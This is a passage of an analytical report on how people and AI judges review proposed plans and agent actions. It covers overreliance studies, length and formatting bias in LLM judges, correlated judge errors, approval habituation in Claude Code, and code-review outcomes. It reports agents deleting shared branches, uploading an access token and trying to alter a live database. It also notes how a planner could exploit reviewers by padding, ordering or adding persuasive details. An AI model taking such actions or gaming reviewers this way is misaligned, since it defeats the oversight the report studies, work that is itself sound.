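Listing a plan's steps therefore doesn't by itself make people check them. All six plans were lists, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse with plain prose. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made reviewers more careful, if anything.

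He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required. Wrong answers can even be more believable than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study. When an AI answered without explanation or sources, participants agreed with 67 per cent of its right answers and 78 per cent of its wrong ones. The researchers chose hard questions on purpose and don't regard this as a general result. But selecting a planner's proposals for approval has a similar effect, because it also favours cases that reviewers get wrong.

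People make similar mistakes with finished work, where there is more to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without producing an error message. They were often very confident even when they missed these silent faults. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

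### The cost of checking

People may skip a check because it takes too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one, correctly 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and some got the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

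Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on the hardest ones, which were 50-by-50 grids. The written path didn't help at any level of difficulty. It described the same kind of route as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each word on the maze themselves.

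This is close to a direct test of one property, because the two explanations had the same content and differed mainly in how much work it took to check them. That difference may also explain why the numbered plans helped so little. Readers could inspect each step, but they had to compare it with the request and the assistant's rules. A committee faces the same work when a migration schedule lists fifty tasks without their dependencies.

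Vasconcelos et al. then made the errors more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this small follow-up accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. Someone who accepts every suggestion is right about 80 per cent of the time, so perfect checking adds about 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. A hospital has far more at stake, but a committee member who approves a bad plan may personally lose very little.

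These explanations helped because they always revealed the error. A planner trying to get its plan chosen has no reason to draw the path through the wall. The hospital could get a similar benefit by deciding itself what the plan must show, such as a diagram of every connection between the old system and other software.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation in its test of explanations. Thirty people judged plans from a GPT-4o planner for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the plans were correct. On average, people judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one, while their trust in the planner hardly changed. However, each explanation said whether the plan was correct and named any faulty step. People read this before giving their verdict, whereas without explanations they learned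 whether the plan was correct only afterwards. The improvement therefore shows that an accurate review helps, though 12 per cent of verdicts were still wrong with one. It doesn't show that a planner's own account of its reasoning would help.

In another part of the experiment, people could choose a step from which the planner would rewrite its plan. Trust after the rewrite averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the ordinary planner, while the number of correct verdicts fell from 1.52 to 1.38. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results at most weakly suggest that taking part in a revision makes people trust the result too much.

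Stating a planner's assumptions should be more useful, since reviewers have trouble noticing unstated context. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with an agent that does tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies with twelve people each. In the first, people used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps and summaries, and missed small but important errors. One person believed a log entry that said the agent had added three items to a food order, although the order contained only two.

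The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification summary. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy was about the same, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. But the higher confidence suggests that committees that ask vendors to list their assumptions may mistake an incomplete list for a complete one.

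### Detail that makes success seem likelier

Extra detail can also make reviewers less accurate. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future that includes both events includes the suspension:

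P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high estimates. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, so the two events together seemed more likely than the suspension alone, even though a combination of events can't be more likely than either one of them.

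A causal connection between details seems to matter more than the amount of detail. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, only 29 per cent made this mistake.

A vendor could use the same effect by writing "the conversion tool will halve the work on doctors' notes, and the migration will finish on time". Both claims have to come true, so together they are less likely than the second alone, but they may seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that imagining how a plan will unfold leads people to overestimate its chance of success. They picture a single series of likely steps, and each of the many ways it could fail seems improbable, as in the earlier fifty-step plan.

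Some details make a plan more likely to succeed. If the vendor names the person who will rebuild the link to the pharmacy, the committee learns that the vendor knows about the link and has someone to fix it. The rule about probabilities applies to details that have to come true for the plan to work, such as the performance of the new tool. A long plan contains both kinds, often in the same paragraph, and a planner who wants the plan to be chosen can add details that have to come true with almost no effort.

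People can recognise the mistake when someone points it out, at least in simple cases. In a betting problem with dice, 76 per cent of students chose the valid argument when they saw it next to the tempting one. But Tversky and Kahneman report that a similar argument worked much less well in a problem about a woman's personality and career. Migration plans are more like that problem than the dice problem.

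### Longer arguments

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of the explanations given with an AI's answers. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Spending more time checking a claim may not help much either. In a fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between time spent and accuracy was only about 0.1. People who had passages or AI explanations to consult were also too confident when they were wrong.

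AI judges respond to longer arguments in a similar way. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. Exactly one of the two answers was correct each time. The challenges included the other model's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. They also tried a casual assertion ("The answer should be C") and a neutral format in which the model compared both arguments side by side.

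| Form of the challenge | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Share of accepted challenges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32% | 16% | 66% |
| Half of the reasoning | 52% | 34% | 60% |
| Full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 59% |
| Casual assertion | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 56% | 31% | 64% |

The last column, calculated as if right and wrong challenges were equally common, shows that fuller reasoning made the models accept challenges more often but did not make their acceptance more reliable. Full reasoning still led them to correct more mistakes overall, because they had rejected too many right challenges when they saw only an answer. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid false positives would prefer the short challenges, while one who wants to find every improvement would prefer the long ones.

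Casual assertions persuaded the models most often, so an argument doesn't have to be long to persuade them. The models did better when they saw the arguments side by side than when the same full reasoning was presented as a challenge. This is a reason to have AI judges compare competing plans in a fresh session instead of letting a planner argue with them. The wrong challenges were unintentional mistakes by other models, so a planner trained against one of these judges might get far more wrong challenges accepted.

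### Length bias with the content held fixed

Full reasoning contains more information than half of it, so those results don't isolate length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated length by pairing answers with expanded versions that had the same content but were about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

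| AI judge | Length bias | Bias towards formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges preferred padding, one was close to neutral and one slightly preferred the shorter text. These models are no longer current, and the scores come from only 50 pairs for each kind of bias, but the variation between judges matters more than any single score. A planner can't assume that every judge will prefer a longer plan, but it can easily learn a particular judge's preference by submitting the same plan at several lengths.

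In 25 other pairs, one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and all five judges preferred the complete one between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. So the judges that liked padding could tell when something was missing, but they also gave credit for text that added nothing.

Four of the five AI judges preferred formatted text more often than people did. The test compared the same content with and without features such as headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while the four judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Dividing a plan into neat sections may therefore raise an AI judge's score even if none of the sections is easier to check.

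Better instructions helped somewhat. In the most successful correction in Soumik's study, the judge scored each answer on five criteria and reasoned step by step. The judge then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and declared a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Still, no judge's agreement exceeded 71 per cent, and the people providing the preferences may themselves have been biased towards longer answers.

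A committee could instead make all plans the same length. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested this with AI summaries of 200 articles. Asking the models for a set number of words wasn't enough, because only 7 to 60 per cent of first drafts, depending on the model, came within a tenth of the target. After the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries until they met the length requirement, the longer summary in each pair won about 57 per cent of the time, down from about 74 per cent. The average difference in length between winner and loser had shrunk from 13 or 14 words to about one, so much of the remaining preference probably reflects what the summaries covered. But the rewriting also changed the summaries' content, so length may not explain the whole drop. In plan review, a strict page limit has the further drawback that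 planners must leave something out and will choose what it is.

Developers can also correct a reward model internally. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of five reward models on school mathematics, in which a language model had rewritten solutions to be two or three times as long without changing the answer. Four of the five were less accurate when the correct solution was long than when it was concise. A correction that removes the reward model's response to length made all four more accurate on long correct solutions, three of them significantly, with one rising from 56 to 76 per cent. Their accuracy on concise correct solutions hardly changed.

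Before the correction, the fifth reward model, an older one called DeBERTa, chose long correct solutions 84 per cent of the time and concise correct ones about half the time. Afterwards, it was right a little less than half the time on both. It seems to have been rewarding length, with almost no ability to judge the mathematics. Even after a correction removes a bias, the reviewer still needs some other way to recognise a good plan.

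### Errors that AI judges share

Adding reviewers helps only as far as they make different mistakes, as the earlier formula for averaging several scores showed. Two strong judges will agree often simply because both are usually right, so measuring their shared errors requires a correction for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, for an expected agreement of 82 per cent. The similarity of their errors is then

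(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they always err together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities that models give each answer.

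They then asked nine AI judges to mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent, against 41 for the smaller Qwen model).

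The likely mechanism is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer itself, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The judge therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones, because it marks down correct answers that it would have got wrong. An AI judge reviewing plans might likewise approve one that omits the pharmacy link because it wouldn't have thought of the link either, and reject a better plan whose reasoning it can't follow.

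Bansal and colleagues found that models rated their own research ideas almost no higher than other models did. Those models gave numerical forecasts of an idea's result, whereas these judges compared an answer with what they believed to be true. Self-preference may depend on the task, which would explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

Kim and colleagues found shared errors across a large number of models. One set of multiple-choice questions was answered by 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend, which suggests that better models will not automatically make better panels.

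Shared errors can also block good proposals. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms judged independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen language models to rank real résumés, about 20 per cent got none. A researcher whose proposal is unfamiliar to one AI reviewer may likewise gain little by applying to other funders.

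More recent judges show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three Google models. Using leading models from different companies therefore added almost no independence. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Three leading models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

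On the test described earlier, the three leading models on their own slightly outperformed a mixed panel of eleven. On a second test, about the safety of AI responses, the mixed panel did better. Its vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the leading models' majority vote. The leading models were individually right 71 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The difference between the panels is small, but it suggests that weaker judges with different errors are most useful where strong judges are unreliable, as they probably are when judging untried plans.

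Using different models together also has limits. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, measured from the models' internal activity, from 0.36 to 0.26. Errors can still go undetected, because two models can be wrong in the same consistent way and leave no contradiction for a checker to find.

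Adding a different kind of AI judge may not catch the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, at marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. Both kinds gave lower marks than human raters did, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, although the data can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as similar training. If missing conventions are the cause, the problem is unstated context on the reviewer's side, and writing the conventions down may help more than adding another judge.

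## Approval records from AI agents and code review

In the previous experiments, researchers chose the plans and the tasks. Companies that run AI agents also record whether users approve or reject what an agent proposes to do in their own projects. Most of these records come from programming, where agents are most common. They cover far more decisions than any experiment, but nobody assigned the tasks, agents or reviewers at random.

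### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user for permission by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic a few months later, reports 97 per cent.

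We can't tell from either figure how carefully users read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user rejects those ten and approves the other 99 per cent. A user who rejects ten requests at random has the same approval rate but lets through nearly all of the dangerous ones.

Many of the approvals were probably correct. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent Codex. Only 720 needed approval, because they went outside the area in which the agent could act freely, and an AI reviewer approved 713 of them. An AI reviewer may be too lenient, but it doesn't approve actions because it is tired from reviewing many others.

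Habit seems to matter as well. A research firm hired by Anthropic had 1,053 professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, compared with about 16 if people and the check had erred independently. Adding a person's approval to the automated check would therefore have helped very little.

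The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like growing habit, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who read least from the start. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, so it had an interest in what they showed.

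Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more closely than other approval requests because there are fewer of them and more depends on each. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort before the work has started, and a user may do so only because reading it prompted a better idea. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who couldn't edit plans trusted flawed ones as often as sound ones, so frequent rejections don't prove that users judge plans well.

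The approval rates also leave out actions that users have allowed to run without a permission request. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. About half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that allows some commands to run without a request.

### How supervision changes with experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have had. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message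 and the point where the agent stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible if mistakes become visible while they are still easy to correct. However, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The default settings also pushed new users towards manual approval.

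Users' reasons for interrupting give some evidence about unstated context. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). A user watching the work can notice that the agent lacks a fact, but someone approving the plan beforehand may have no reason to think of it.

People seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because they rely on Claude's classifications, which sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. An ordinary explanation for the difference is that approving every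 action becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

### The size of a code change

Code review offers much better evidence on length than permission requests do. A developer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes to a program's files. Other people comment on it and decide whether to *merge* it into the program.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes an early industrial study at the technology company Cisco. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews using software made by Smart Bear, which also analysed the results. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change exceeded 200 lines, and they found few when they read quickly. Smart Bear recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a change of 2,000 lines would take four or five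 hours to read, and Smart Bear thought concentration began to fail after 60 to 90 minutes.

The study counted the defects that reviewers found, because nobody knew how many the code contained. If large changes contain more routine code, they may have fewer defects per line, and the drop in defects found per line would then exaggerate how much reviewers missed.

In about 15 per cent of the Cisco reviews, the code's author had added notes to guide the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. The authors may have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have only checked that the code matched the notes, without asking whether it was the right code to write. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the program. But the notes could still have hidden some defects.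 A better test would have been to compare how many defects emerged later in code reviewed with and without notes. The same test would be just as useful for a vendor's explanation of its migration plan.

Splitting a code change into parts didn't help reviewers find more defects in a controlled experiment (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018, *The effects of change decomposition on code review*). Of 28 developers and students, half reviewed one pull request that mixed two unrelated changes, and half reviewed the same changes as two separate requests. Those with separate requests raised fewer false alarms and looked up more of the surrounding code, but didn't understand the purpose of the changes any better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The program was also small, about 3,000 lines, and separating changes may matter more when a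 reviewer can't keep the whole program in mind.

*First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which a file's position in a code change affected whether reviewers found one type of defect, an error in an unusual "corner case". *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) states that reviewers in that experiment were 64 per cent more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Review software usually lists files alphabetically, but a planner can choose the order of a plan.

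Rahman and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7 per cent, so going from two files to ten roughly halves those odds. The effect on later faults was much weaker. Of the files listed first, 56.7 per cent later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of those listed thirtieth. These rates are so high that many of the fixes may have been unrelated to the change under review.

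Files in pull requests of about ten files were the least likely to need a later fix, while those in very small or very large requests were more likely to need one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that developers make many tiny changes to files that were already troublesome. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code. The number of comments on a plan would likewise be a poor measure of its safety.

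### Whether people merge AI-written changes

Most comparisons find that people merge AI-written changes somewhat less often than human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports merge rates of 83.8 per cent for AI-written changes and 91.0 per cent for human ones, and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports 76.8 and 82.8 per cent.

These averages depend heavily on which projects people use agents in. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4 per cent of agent-written changes that did not disclose the agent's role, compared with 78.9 per cent of human changes. But within the same project, they were 4 percentage points less likely to merge these agent changes than human ones. Agents evidently did much of their work in projects whose maintainers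 merge nearly everything. For changes that disclosed the agent's role, the gap within projects was 10.4 points. Reviewers may have distrusted those changes, or people may have used openly labelled agents for different tasks.

Reviewers can reject a good change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that most rejections had to do with the project, for example because the change was too large or someone else had already made it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which only 35.7 per cent of rejected agent changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. Approval also depends on the submitter. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics dominated the outcome for both human-written and AI-written changes.

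Studies disagree about how the size of a change relates to its acceptance. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found no significant link between the number of files and merging, although each additional *commit* (a saved set of edits) reduced the odds of merging by about 5 per cent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same collection of pull requests, called AIDev, have reached opposite conclusions about size, acceptance and review effort because they included different agents and projects. Size also varies with the task, since fixing a spelling mistake usually takes far fewer lines than adding a payment system.

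A clear description may help a code change pass review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster when agents wrote more structured descriptions, but it cautions that those changes may have been easier. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people were less likely to merge agent changes whose descriptions didn't match the code. Reviewers can compare the two because the code already exists, unlike the hospital's migration.

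### How much review these changes receive

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, and by their counts a person took part in reviewing about 16 per cent. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the AI-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. The missing reviews therefore seem to reflect the projects more than whether an AI or a person wrote the change. Somebody may also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

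In those shared projects, 26 per cent of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix something, compared with 2 per cent of their comments on human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. Maintainers have little reason to review a change they don't want, so this correlation does not show how much a review improves a change's chances.

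### Faults that appear after approval

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often merged changes needed repair. For each change, they looked for a fix within 30 days that edited one of the same files. They then used an AI judge, which they had checked against human verdicts, to decide whether the fix repaired the earlier change. They found such repairs for 3.7 per cent of AI-written changes and 2.3 per cent of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

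In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) instead looked for *reverts* (developers undoing a change) over 90 days. The merge rates below come from Kraishan's counts of proposed and merged changes.

| Author of the change | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
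| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people in how often developers reverted their changes. Size doesn't explain this, because their typical changes were almost equally long. Claude Code's typical change was far longer. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 75 minutes for it, compared with eight for a typical human change. Yet its revert rate was no higher, which is some evidence against a simple rule that longer changes hide more serious faults. However, the comparison included only 267 of its merged changes, and users may have given it different work.

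An agent can do well on one of these measures of failure and badly on the other. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study, but it had the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5 per cent, among the agents followed by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Its faults may have been small enough to repair without undoing the whole change. Kraishan's method could also overcount reverts, because it searched for messages about reverts to the most-changed file and would catch some reverts of other people's changes to that file. Both studies used the AIDev collection, whose changes date mostly from the first half of 2025, so the agents were much weaker than current ones.

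Changes that took more commits and more review activity before approval were more likely to need a fix afterward. Among changes in the same project with the same number of files, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that ten times as many commits went with 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, and ten times as much review activity went with 2.4 times the odds. Reviewing a change presumably doesn't make it worse, so the likely reason is that hard problems lead to both more comments and more mistakes.

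These studies measure how often approved work went wrong, and they can't separate exploitability from honest mistakes.

### What a revert can't undo

Unlike a committee reading a plan, a code reviewer can run the program and its tests before approving a change, and can compare the old and new files line by line. If a fault appears later, developers can usually restore the earlier version. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than checking code.

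Restoring the code doesn't reverse what the program did in the meantime. It won't recall emails that a faulty program sent or refund a customer it charged twice, and any patients' records the program deleted are lost unless there is a backup. Agents can also do damage directly. At Anthropic, one agent deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

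Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's study of autonomy sampled 998,481 actions by agents that companies had built on its models, and Claude judged 0.8 per cent of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude worked from the surrounding text and couldn't see what happened afterwards, or whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files hundreds of times, and the study counted each edit as one action, the same as a payment.

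The share of plans that contain an irreversible action must be larger than the share of actions that are irreversible. If each action in a 100-action plan had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the plan would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would make the true figure lower. But a single irreversible action can affect a plan's option value more than the other 99 actions do.

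Even when a faulty change is reversible, it stays in place until someone notices the fault. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, but their method couldn't count later fixes. They also cite research in which 22.7 per cent of the problems that automated checking tools had found in agents' code were still there in the latest version of the program.

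## Investments, grants and infrastructure projects

Investors, research funders and transport ministries can't test a plan before they approve it, the way code reviewers can, and they may wait years to learn whether they chose well. Their records are therefore a closer match to the hospital's problem. The people who propose start-ups, research and railways gain from approval, and researchers have followed up many of their plans. Most of these records are limited because people rarely learn how a rejected plan would have turned out.

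### Start-up pitches

Accelerators are firms that give new companies a small investment and some training. Many ask applicants for a short video in which the founders introduce themselves and their idea. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma collected 1,139 of these videos from applications to five American accelerators between 2010 and 2019. Each accelerator offered a standard investment, so it only had to decide whether to invest. Half of the videos lasted 68 seconds or less, which gave founders little time to say anything a reviewer could check.

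Software scored the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, along with their tone of voice and choice of words. Hu and Ma combined the scores into one measure of how positive the delivery was. The measure mostly reflects how excited and cheerful the founders sounded, and their faces and words contribute little to it. When human raters compared two videos, they picked the one the measure scored as more positive about 90 per cent of the time.

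The accelerators funded 8.5 per cent of applicants. Applicants whose delivery was one standard deviation more positive were 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, a relative increase of about a third. The difference was still 2.6 points after Hu and Ma controlled for the founders' education, work experience and other characteristics. It was about nine times as large for all-female teams as for all-male teams.

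Among the companies that won funding, those with more positive pitches did worse, even though enthusiasm might be expected to be a good sign because founders with strong companies have more to be enthusiastic about. A pitch one standard deviation more positive was associated with an 8.9-percentage-point lower chance of raising further venture capital and a 4.3-point lower chance of still having a working website. Hu and Ma favor the explanation that investors held enthusiastic founders to a lower standard, so less enthusiastic founders won funding only if their companies were unusually good. These comparisons cover fewer than 200 companies and can't show that enthusiasm itself does any harm.

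To find out why delivery mattered, Hu and Ma had 102 management students at Yale watch ten pitches each, decide which companies to back and estimate each company's chance of survival. The students earned more points for backing companies that had done well and for accurate estimates. An increase of one standard deviation in the positivity of a pitch's delivery raised their survival estimates by 2 percentage points. Among the companies in the experiment that had received investment, the same increase went with an actual survival rate 11.7 points lower. Hu and Ma add the two figures to get an error of 13.7 points. They conclude that mistaken beliefs account for 82 per cent of the bias in the students' decisions, and that the rest is a taste for positive pitches that remains when beliefs are equal.

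The estimate that 82 per cent of the effect is due to beliefs is less certain than the finding that delivery changed beliefs. Most of the 13.7 points come from the companies' poor survival, which Hu and Ma measured on the funded companies among only 62 videos. Using the 4.3-point drop from their larger sample would lower the share due to beliefs to 67 per cent. If delivery were unrelated to survival, the share would be 40 per cent, and taste would matter more than belief. Showing reviewers the track record of enthusiastic founders can correct a belief but may not change a taste, so the distinction matters when choosing a remedy.

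None of this evidence measures exploitability directly. Nobody filmed the same founders presenting the same company in two ways, so unrecorded differences between founders could explain part of the effect.

### Reviewers inside and outside the field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether reviewers who know a proposal's subject well score it differently from reviewers who know it less well. They ran the test at an American medical school that was offering grants for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The proposals were about six pages long and carried no names. Reviewers worked alone and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

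Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from the reviewer's own field by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. The most distant reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the distance must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that anyone can see what a proposal promises but only an expert can see what is wrong with it.

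The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers' errors vary more when a plan is unfamiliar. Here, the distant reviewers gave higher scores than the close ones, but their scores were no more spread out, so a committee watching for disagreement would have noticed nothing unusual.

This generosity distorts the ranking when one proposal goes to experts and its rival to outsiders, which planners can sometimes arrange. Li (2013) reports in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* that NIH applicants usually knew who most of a committee's long-standing members were, suggested the committee they preferred and got their first choice. Similarly, a vendor with a weak billing plan would benefit from presenting it to the hospital's computing staff.

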